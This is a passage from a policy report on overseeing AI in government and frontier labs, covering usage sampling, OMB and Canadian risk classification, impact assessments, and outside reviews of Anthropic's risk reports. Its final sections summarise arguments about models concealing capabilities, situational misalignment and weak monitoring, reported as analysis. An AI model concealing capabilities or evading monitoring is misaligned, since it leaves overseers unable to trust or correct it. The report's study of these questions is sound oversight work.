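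A provider can't easily keep a list of its model's uses. It sees prompts and answers, but usually can't know that a summary later led an official to refuse a claim.

### Sampling what people actually do

The third option is to examine a sample of real requests instead of listing uses in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures from such samples, so readers can see what this kind of system would look like.

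In September 2025, OpenAI released *How people are using ChatGPT*, which it described as the largest study of consumer ChatGPT use to date. It has since turned the work into a regular series. *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026, and *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work-related use into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. To protect privacy, software removes personal details from the messages, and programs called classifiers then assign each message to a category. OpenAI says its researchers do not see the raw text.

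Business use is covered in a separate series, and a December study looked at which departments use OpenAI's strongest models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reported that requests to these models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November. The researchers also tested whether a benchmark of professional tasks could predict where use would grow, and found a correlation of 0.34 between improvement on the benchmark and growth in use across 19 departments. Tests before release therefore only weakly predict where people will use a model, which is a good reason to monitor use after release.

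How often a company samples usage also matters. Anthropic (2026) sampled a single week, 5 to 12 February, for the March edition of its Economic Index. For the June edition it switched to small daily samples, and found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The February sample would have missed this surge. Benefits offices also have deadlines, and errors probably matter most when thousands of people are asking the same question.

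### Letting outsiders into the data

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic went further and let outsiders choose the questions. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the pilot, in which the Stanford lab, a University of Oxford lab, and METR (a non-profit that evaluates frontier models) each studied about 250,000 conversations.

A researcher writes a question, such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The researcher receives only the descriptions and the number of conversations in each cluster, after Anthropic staff have reviewed them for privacy.

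Anthropic tested these protections by giving the results to a security lab at Imperial College London and asking it to identify users, according to the company's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. It could not identify any users, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. This is fairly strong evidence that the published results are safe, but Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

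That will improve privacy but make rare harms harder to see. In the benefits office, suppose one request in 10,000 leads a caseworker to misread a disability rule, which makes 440 cases a year. A random sample of 5,000 requests would have about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25, but a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove them from the results or merge them into a larger group.

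Outsiders also have no way to check whether the categories are right. Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The partners first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that they could read. But WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. It also warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if a question forces it to name one.

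Anthropic drew the samples and had the final say over what data to share. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly those describing how people got around its safeguards. The contracts let the researchers publish unflattering findings, and Anthropic released the same results to the public, so anyone can dispute the researchers' interpretation. Anthropic was more open than the law required, but it chose three groups it already knew and could end the programme at any time.

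The benefits office would not have appeared in the pilot anyway, because Anthropic excluded conversations on its business plans and all traffic through its API, which software firms use to build products on a model. The Economic Index includes API traffic, but only what customers send directly to Anthropic, so it would not cover an assistant that reaches Claude through another company's servers.

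Public agencies may have a simpler option. The agency, or the firm that supplies its assistant, holds the logs of what caseworkers asked, and the agency already has access to the claimants' files. Every quarter, a supervisor could read a few hundred randomly chosen requests, compare the answers with the files, and see which decisions the answers informed. This would catch only fairly common problems, and staff would need to know about it. But the supervisor could see whether a summary was correct and what happened to the claimant afterwards, which an outside researcher cannot.

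### Connecting the records

Each of these records is more useful if someone can connect it to the others. Stein and colleagues proposed this in 2024, in a position paper that sets out what governments could ask for and did not test it in practice. They distinguish three kinds of information:

- Integration data concern where a model is in use, such as the number of users and the volume of requests from each industry or region. The hosts usually have these.
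- Application data concern what people ask for and how far the system can act by itself, for example by browsing the web. Application developers usually have these.
- Impact and incident data concern harm, near misses and misuse. Surveys, complaints and outside observers often supply these better than companies do.

Linking these kinds of data can help investigators find causes. Suppose three benefits offices in different states all see wrongful refusals rise in the same month. Each office would probably look for a local explanation. Integration data would show that all three use assistants built on the same model, and application data would show that caseworkers in all three use it to summarise medical evidence. Investigators could then test a likely cause and would know which other offices to warn. Stein and colleagues give a similar example from hiring, where a few systems that screen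 applications for many employers could spread the same bias across all of them.

Governments now collect some of this information. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, and OMB has its agency-level file, but neither source of integration data shows how many requests each model handles. For application use, governments depend mostly on what companies choose to publish, apart from the entries that agencies write for their own riskier systems. Legal requirements are most developed for incidents. California requires frontier developers to report them, and the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems after sale and report serious incidents, although the postponement covers some of them.

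These records would be hard to join. Agencies name a vendor on OMB's form, a Californian incident report concerns a model, and the companies' usage figures identify neither the agency nor the decision. The permanent identifiers needed for a model list would help with the first two. For the third, Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer surveys. A statistical office could collect request volumes by model and sector in the same way, without seeing anyone's conversations.

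Companies would have reasons to resist, since competitors could use the figures to find unserved markets. Stein and colleagues also see a risk in asking for counts of misuse, because a company that has to report every case it detects has a reason to detect fewer.

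## Risk classification: deciding which systems get close scrutiny

Most systems in a government inventory require little work from the agency beyond listing them and answering some questions. American agencies must do more for systems labeled high-impact. Under Vought's memorandum, the agency must test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards, train the staff who use it, arrange human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. If it can't do all this and has no waiver, it must stop using the AI. The label also affects what the public can read, because agencies answer inventory questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact systems in use.

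In the US, the agency that would have to do this work also chooses the system's risk label. OMB can ask to see the agency's reasoning, but no outside body has to approve the choice. Canadian departments have less freedom because a questionnaire score sets each system's impact level.

### What counts as "a principal basis"

OMB has defined the risky category twice, in 2024 and 2025. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Biden administration's memorandum, labelled AI as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or organisation that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal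 basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The 2025 definition has a single high-impact category, which leaves out the environment but keeps the words "a principal basis".

Neither memorandum defines that phrase. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the federal personnel office, splits the 2025 definition into two steps, in which an agency asks first whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, and then whether the decision significantly affects someone's rights, job, safety or other protected interest. The effect of a hiring decision is usually obvious, so any dispute will be about how much the decision relies on the AI.

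Commentators disagree about how much changed in 2025. Brookings describes a move from AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that is "the principal basis" for it, which would be a much narrower category. Friedler and Selbst (2025) conclude in their law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, that the set of systems "remains largely consistent". Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum, so she has some stake in its legacy. Langevin takes a middle position, arguing that both versions centre on "principal basis" but that the new category is "not merely semantic" because it determines which agencies must apply safeguards.

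Much of the disagreement comes from reading different passages. Each memorandum has a definition and a separate list of purposes, such as deciding benefit claims or predicting reoffending, for which OMB presumes that AI is risky. The definitions are very similar. The lists are not. In 2024 the presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. In 2025 it applies to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed area, so an agency has to settle the hardest question before the presumption can help. (Brookings also quotes the phrase with "the", where the memorandum has "a". The difference matters, because a decision can have several principal bases.)

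The benefits office's assistant, for example, writes summaries that surely influence decisions on claims, so under the 2024 list the office would have had to presume the system was risky and argue otherwise. Under the 2025 list, it can start by arguing that the assistant only organizes the file. According to a footnote in the new memorandum, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result, which supports this argument.

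It also became easier for agencies to decide that a use on the list does not meet the definition. In 2024 only the agency's chief AI officer could make that decision. The officer could not delegate it, had to base it on a written risk assessment of that system, and had to send OMB the evidence within 30 days. Since 2025, "an appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule the decision and must give it to OMB on request. Agencies still have to publish a summary of each decision.

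OMB also removed some entries from the list itself. Friedler and Selbst note that these include election infrastructure and a wide range of educational uses, such as software that detects cheating or monitors students online. California classifies two tools of this kind at its state university as high-risk. A federal agency could still label such a tool high-impact under the general definition, but it would have to reach that conclusion without a prompt from the list.

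So Friedler and Selbst are right about the definition, and Brookings is right that the test in the list became stricter. An agency that wants to apply the rules fully would flag nearly the same systems under either memorandum, but a reluctant agency could more easily avoid flagging systems under the second.

### How the labels moved

By Brookings' count, agencies flagged 351 uses as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and 445 as high-impact in 2025. The number rose by about a quarter while the whole inventory grew by 69%, so the flagged share fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. This is weak evidence that agencies relabelled uses, because many of the new entries were research projects that don't make decisions about people. If none of NASA's entries was high-impact, excluding them would raise the 2025 share to about 14%.

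Following the same systems from one year to the next is a better test. Das and colleagues compared the labels of the uses they had linked across the two inventories. One of the 2025 labels, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", is for uses on OMB's list that the agency thinks fall outside the definition of high-impact.

| Label in 2024 | Linked uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed, but not high-impact | Not high-impact | Blank |
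|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting only | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety-impacting only | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

Of the 272 linked uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 44 (about one in six) left the top category. Uses with a single label in 2024 left more often (25%) than those with both labels (9%), so some of these changes may reflect agencies honestly reconsidering borderline cases.

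The agencies' explanations are too incomplete to settle the matter. OMB's form required a written reason from an agency that chose "presumed, but not high-impact", but not from one that chose plain "not high-impact". Of the 28 departures that used the plain label, 18 came with no reason, including all of those at Veterans Affairs. So at most 26 of the 44 departures came with an explanation.

Many of the reasons that agencies did give were boilerplate. Government-wide, 110 entries had the "presumed, but not" label in 2025, mostly for uses that were new, unlinked or unflagged the year before. Agencies wrote justifications for 109 of these, using only 69 different texts. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, stating that the system "does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on anyone the memorandum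 protects, which is just the definition of high-impact with a "not" added. One of the 32 was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for searching public records. Justice described the tool's output in identical words in both years, but classified it as rights-impacting in 2024 and as no longer high-impact in 2025. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and after the change it no longer had to answer.

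Other agencies at least wrote about the system in question:

- Homeland Security argued that staff could use one tool's results only for "investigative leads", never to decide on enforcement. But a lead can determine whom officers investigate in the first place.
- Customs and Border Protection pointed out that facial matching at airline check-in was optional for travellers. That is relevant to consent, but it doesn't explain what happens to a traveller whom the software fails to match.
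- The Department of Energy wrote of several systems that they were still in development and that it had not determined their impact. This is a fair reason to wait, though not to conclude that a system falls outside the category.

Two offices in the same department even disagreed about the same tool. PATTERN estimates how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend, a purpose on OMB's list. It was labelled rights-impacting in both of its 2024 entries, but in 2025 the Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact and the Bureau of Prisons did not. Veterans Affairs also classified two lines of ultrasound scanner, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95, differently. They had the same labels in 2024 and the same described output in 2025, but only the Vivid iq stayed in the top category. Neither entry gives a reason for the difference.

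Software that sorts cases is especially hard to classify. The Social Security Administration uses one model to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly, and others to flag claims that probably contain an error. A person still decides every claim, but two claimants with equally good cases may wait very different lengths of time because one file was easier for a model to process. Das and colleagues found that agencies had labelled almost half of such tools high-impact. Agencies left the rest out of that category because a person makes the final decision.

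Brookings ran a similar comparison and found that 175 flagged uses kept their label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Its totals are smaller because it matched entries only by agency and name, while Das and colleagues also paired entries whose titles had changed. The share of flagged uses that lost the label was almost the same, at 15% for Brookings and 16% for Das and colleagues. In more than half of the cases Brookings found, the agency's reason for removing the label was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

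The evidence shows that an agency could remove a system from scrutiny without giving outsiders enough information to judge whether it should have. Neither study shows that the new labels were wrong, since both relied on the agencies' own entries. About 80 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024 also have no link to a later entry.

### The Dutch auditors' warning

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), which found so few government systems in the Algorithm Register, also identified a reason to expect risk labels to drift downwards. The auditors asked organisations to sort their systems into the AI Act's risk categories. Of the 287 systems in use or under trial, the organisations classed 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high risk. They didn't know the category of the other 42.

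The auditors argue that organisations have a reason to put their systems in a lower risk category. Under the Act, a high-risk system will have to meet strict requirements, while a limited-risk system only requires the organisation to be open about using AI, and a minimal-risk system brings no extra duties. This conflict of interest is strongest where an organisation builds its own software, because the Act generally makes the developer responsible for classifying a system and for meeting most of the requirements that follow. Organisations had built 115 of the 287 systems entirely in-house and rated 17 of those high-risk.

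One organisation told the auditors that its developers spent so much time accounting for their AI that the work could be paralysing. The auditors therefore found a motive for labelling systems as lower risk than they are, but they did not measure how often this happens. They relied on what organisations reported and did not check whether any label was correct.

In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, the court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, called it a problem that the government has to assess its own risks, and wanted some form of outside control. The cabinet replied that it would make risk assessment more coherent across government, which Irrgang welcomed, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024). A common method would help with inconsistencies like the one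 over PATTERN, but it would do less about the incentive to understate risks, because an organisation can also understate them on a standard form.

### Why a narrow category can be right

There is a good case for keeping the top risk category small. Suppose an agency has 2,000 hours a year for reviewing AI. If it flags 40 systems, each gets 50 hours, enough to test the software and talk to the staff who use it. If it flags 400 to be safe, each gets five hours, and the reviewer will probably spend them filling in the form. A fraud detector that stops people's benefits would then get no more attention than a program that sorts the post.

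OMB's 2025 memorandum asks agencies to keep safeguards "proportionate to the anticipated risk". Some Dutch organisations similarly limit which systems get a full assessment. They told the auditors that a full assessment takes a long time and that they often couldn't tell when it was good enough, so they began with a short scan to decide whether a system needed one.

The 2024 memorandum let a chief AI officer make one decision for a group of closely related systems, as long as their risks were substantially identical and the assessment covered each of them. This could justify Justice's repeated sentence, since writing 32 separate explanations for near-identical tools would waste time. However, Justice's entries contain no sign of such an assessment.

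A small high-impact category works only if agencies put the right systems in it, and checking this need not take much work. Das and colleagues want an explanation for every change of category. It would give the old and new labels, the office responsible and the evidence considered, and state whether the system changed or only the criteria did. Writing one would take an official perhaps an hour for each of the 44 uses that left the category. An auditor could also draw a random sample from the roughly 3,200 entries without the high-impact label. If 5% of those entries should have had it, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one mistake.

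### Counting the computing used in training

Lawmakers classify frontier models very differently, by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread across the European market. California's SB 53 and New York's law set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

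A developer can estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their average speed and the length of the training run. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second will perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. That model would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

The developer does this calculation in both the EU and California. In the EU, it must then notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. A US agency with a system on OMB's list decides for itself whether the system is an exception. California has no office that classifies developers or their models, so a developer that wrongly placed itself under the threshold might escape notice until the state's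 attorney general investigated.

A regulator who doubts the figure can compare it with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. People can still dispute what to include, such as the computing used to generate artificial training data. But two engineers with the same records should get roughly the same answer, while two lawyers may well disagree about what counts as "a principal basis".

The easiest way to avoid the label is to build a capable model with less computing. Training methods improve every year, which makes this easier, and a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which improves its answers without adding to the training total. A fixed threshold therefore tends to miss a growing number of capable models.

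After release, a model's total training compute can rise if the developer trains it further, but it cannot fall. The thresholds can also change, since the European Commission can amend the European one. In California, the Department of Technology, which ran the state's inventory, must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

The bigger weakness is that training computation reveals very little about how a model is used. The model's total doesn't change when caseworkers start refusing claims based on the assistant's summaries. The label would apply to a model far above the threshold even if only a few researchers used it, but not to one just under the threshold that helped decide a million benefit claims.

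### Labels from the Commission and from the companies

The Commission can partly make up for this by designating a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists the evidence the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, ability to act autonomously and reach. A model's reach is presumed to give it a high impact on the market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

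This test comes closer to measuring use than any other frontier rule, but it counts customers and ignores what they do. A model that ten thousand florists use to write advertisements would meet it, but one used only by a national benefits agency would not. A provider that sells through a few large resellers might also look smaller than it is. The Commission can designate a model after release, which is useful because customers may arrive later, and the provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation depends on someone at the Commission or on the panel noticing the model and deciding to act.

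The largest AI companies also set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do. A typical threshold is whether the model could give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and applies stronger safeguards if the model crosses the line. This resembles the arrangement that worried the Dutch auditors, but here the company also writes the categories.

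Companies have nevertheless chosen the stricter label, with its extra safeguards, in some important cases where they were unsure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a higher safety level because it could not rule out that the model needed it. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Some American agencies, by contrast, labelled systems "not high-impact" when they were unsure.

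A company that wanted the lower label could test with weak prompts, stop testing early or interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor. It could also change the rule. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. New tests after release can raise a model's label, but a revised policy can lower it even if the model hasn't changed.

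California's law limits this last option. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk, and if they materially change their framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Veterans Affairs had no such duty when it moved its systems to plain "not high-impact". Under the Californian rule, critics can compare the new, dated version with the old one, even if the justification is poor.

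## Impact assessments and the people who check them

A risk label doesn't explain what might go wrong with a system. Agencies work that out in the impact assessment.

### How Canada scores a system

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to manage the risks. Each answer can earn points. The points for risk add up to a raw score of at most 169:

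| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who built it, who answers for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether staff can explain its output, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, income, how long the effects last |
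| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, steps against bias |

The impact and data questions carry 107 of the 169 points and the algorithm questions only 15, so a simple rule that stops people's benefits can easily score higher than a sophisticated program that sorts mail.

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, of which 10 are for consulting people and 67 are for measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) may deduct 15% from its raw score. There is no partial deduction for earning fewer.

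The final score, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50% and Level III to 75%, with Level IV above that.

Suppose the benefits office is part of a Canadian department, and its assistant has a raw score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the assistant at Level III. If the office earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the assistant at Level II. With 61, the score stays at 90 and the assistant at Level III.

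The deduction changes the level only if the raw score is slightly above a boundary (roughly 43 to 49, 85 to 99, or 127 to 149). These ranges cover about a quarter of the possible scores. A project with a raw score of 60 or 120 ends up at the same level whether it earns all 77 mitigation points or none, so the scoring gives its managers no incentive to add safeguards, though they may have other reasons to do so.

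### What the office no longer has to do

Canada amended its directive in 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft of those amendments from the previous November, lists the duties at each level. Here is how the two levels in the example compare:

| Duty | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system can decide alone, though staff check its quality and can override it | A human must decide |
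| Approval to launch | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department |
| Staff training | General instruction in using and explaining the system | Recurring training that also covers technical aspects |
| Public notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also directs people to a published explanation |
| Outside review | At least one expert | At least one expert |
| Explanation of a refusal | Individual explanation to the client | Individual explanation to the client |

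The biggest loss in moving from Level III to Level II is the requirement that a caseworker make the final decision on each claim. At Level II, the office could let the software refuse claims by itself, as long as staff checked its quality and could override it. The office might have earned its 62nd mitigation point by documenting a consultation or improving its audit trail. Both are useful, but neither replaces a person who notices that a refusal makes no sense.

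The deduction has a reasonable basis. A department that has earned four-fifths of the mitigation points has probably made its system safer, and it will be more willing to do that work if it is rewarded. Claimants also keep their right to an individual explanation. But a single point can determine whether a human has to make the decision, and the scoring is nowhere near precise enough for that.

### When nobody knows the answer

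Under the instructions, departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't identify, but it makes a system look safer when the question is about risk.

Suppose a second office buys the same assistant but knows less about it. It doesn't know, for example, how far the model can explain its output or what personal information the supplier keeps. If the unknown answers are worth six points together, the raw score falls from 90 to 84, which is just under 50%, and the assistant drops to Level II. The first office reached the same level by earning 62 mitigation points.

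Departments must complete the AIA when design begins and again before launch, to confirm that it describes the system they built. The same instruction applies both times, though it makes more sense at the start, when many answers don't exist yet.

With a frontier model, the provider will know many of the answers that the department doesn't. Scoring unknown answers at the maximum would give the department a strong reason to ask, but it would also push some harmless systems into higher levels because a supplier was slow to reply. It would be better to publish these answers as unknown and require real answers before launch to the questions that could change the level.

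### What departments published

Canada's Open Government Portal held one completed AIA in early 2020, 18 at one point in 2024, and 22 later that year, a large share of them from the immigration department. The AI Register lists about 160 systems in production. Many of those fall outside the directive because they have no part in decisions about clients, so the gap doesn't measure non-compliance. Still, 22 published assessments in more than five years is a small number for a compulsory procedure.

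The quality of the answers has also been a concern. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page lists a guide to completing the AIA alongside its timetable for the 2025 amendments. The guide is meant to make answers better and more consistent. The Secretariat also recommends that people with different expertise fill in the form together. Lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists will each notice different problems, and a software team working alone might guess at questions about legal authority.

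Departments still score themselves, and they should be ready to supply supporting documents, but only on request. The 2024 draft would also require a senior official to approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and to send it to the Secretariat before launch. This would identify who approved the claim, but an official who has to approve a summary of how a system is fair will rarely report that it is unfair.

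### Outside reviewers in Canada

The directive's better safeguard is peer review. A department must consult at least one qualified expert for a Level II or III system and at least two for Level IV. It can choose from government specialists, university staff, researchers at non-profits, contractors, and an advisory board named by the Secretariat. Before launch, it must publish either the full review or a plain-language summary.

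Under the earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The 2024 draft removes that option. It also has reviewers examine the AIA and its supporting documents as well as the system, so someone outside the project would at least see how the department arrived at its score.

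The department still chooses the reviewer and, if the reviewer is a contractor, pays for the work. It can also publish a summary that hides criticism, such as two paragraphs mentioning "opportunities for improvement" when the reviewer wrote ten pages of objections. Publishing the full review, with redactions only where security requires them, would prevent this and take almost no effort.

The directive's rules on access to software are also hard to apply to closed frontier models. Departments must obtain and keep every released version of the software components in their systems. The government must retain the right to test proprietary software, and to authorise outsiders to audit it, when an investigation or court case requires this. These terms are sensible for a program that runs on a department's own servers, but providers of closed models don't hand over their weights, and they may retire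 an old version while a claimant's appeal is still pending. The benefits office could save the assistant's answers, but it might be unable to rerun the same version to find out why it gave them.

### American assessments and the Dutch discussion

American impact assessments aren't scored, so a one-point difference can't change an agency's duties. Under Vought's memorandum, the agency describes the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential impacts, its costs, and the plan for reassessing it. The assessment also includes the results of an independent review and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

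A reviewer from inside the agency can see confidential files, knows how the agency works and can start without a procurement contract. But that reviewer may have the same boss as the developers. Outsiders usually can't see the review or the assessment, so they have to rely on the few answers that the agency copies into the public inventory.

Those answers often leave out the most important part, the system's potential impacts. In the 2025 inventory, 102 of the high-impact entries for deployed systems (44.9%) left that question blank, and 94 of those were from Veterans Affairs. Some other entries deferred the answer, although the systems were already in use. As with Veterans Affairs' other blank fields, a blank answer doesn't prove that the department skipped the work, but a veteran reading the inventory can't tell whether it has considered what the software might do to patients.

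The Dutch IAMA is a guided conversation in four parts. Participants first discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm, which public values it serves and what legal basis it has. In the second part they discuss the data and how the algorithm works, and in the third, how staff will use its output and who will supervise them. Finally, they identify the fundamental rights the algorithm could affect and consider how seriously it would interfere with each one, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the aim justifies the interference.

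In one respect, this suits a general-purpose assistant better than the AIA does, because participants can discuss what staff might do with the assistant besides its official purpose. That subject barely comes up on the AIA form, which is built around one decision. Participants also have less reason to slant their answers, since there is no score to lower.

A drawback of the IAMA, as some Dutch organisations complained to the Court of Audit, is that nobody knows when an assessment is good enough. Outsiders also can't easily compare two IAMAs, though they can compare two departments' answers to the same AIA question.

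### Reports on frontier models

The closest European equivalent to an impact assessment for frontier models is the model report under the EU's Code of Practice. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a provider that has signed the Code gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, the risks it examined, the tests it ran, and its reasons for going ahead. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to test the model, with exceptions, such as when the provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The public may get only a summary of the report.

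Anthropic publishes a longer document, the *Risk Report*. The second one came out in August 2026 and covers February to July of that year. It has sections on chemical and biological weapons, automated research and development (AI that does the work of researchers), and misalignment (a model pursuing goals or behaving in ways its developers did not intend).

The misalignment section is built as an argument with eight main claims:

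1. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is likely to cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that it has missed, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that it has missed, and that appears only in some situations, is likely to cause little harm.
5. If the known kind or the situational kind did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
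6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kind that affects behaviour everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineers a misaligned model is low.

This layout makes disagreement easier. A critic who thinks the safeguards are weak can dispute the fifth and sixth claims, then ask how much of the conclusion the other claims still support. An AIA score of 53% is much harder to dispute in this way because it combines 65 answers about different things.

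Anthropic also includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. A model might well spot gaps in an argument, but it can't independently review whether its developer should trust it.

Repeated reports let readers see how a developer's assessments change. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reviews the 186-page report from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material. Few of the American entries discussed earlier include such an open admission of a mistake.

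But this document would be of little use to the benefits office. Like the state laws on frontier models, it deals with catastrophic harm, so the office would still have to assess the risk that its assistant misreads a doctor's letter and costs somebody a disability payment.

### What METR could see, and why it agreed only in part

METR, which took part in Anthropic's usage pilot, has also reviewed several of the company's risk reports. Its most informative review of the misalignment argument is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October.

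The reviewers worked entirely from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

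The reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well and monitors it closely, the next model may be safe for the same reasons. But if it is safe because it can't do much damage, that reassurance weakens as frontier companies make their models more capable. So a regulator shouldn't assume that METR's "low" for the July models also applies to their successors.

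Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, even if every published sentence was true. This is the best evidence here for giving outside reviewers access to confidential material.

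Even with access to the confidential report, the reviewers were relying on Anthropic's own account. They could find weak steps in the argument and notice missing evidence, but they couldn't search the monitoring logs for incidents that Anthropic had left out or failed to notice.

METR's access has varied because it depended on what Anthropic and METR agreed each time. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, interviews and written answers. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). The lightweight October review came later but involved less access than either.

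The terms have since become more generous. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, plus company hardware and workspace. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

A company can still redact an outside assessor's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a leading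 lab speeds up its research would help its rivals.

METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know roughly how much of the argument they have to take on trust. A Canadian department that publishes only a summary of its peer review could publish a similar table.

The same access produced a companion review of Anthropic's August report. Three of METR's reviews show how its conclusions differed from the company's:

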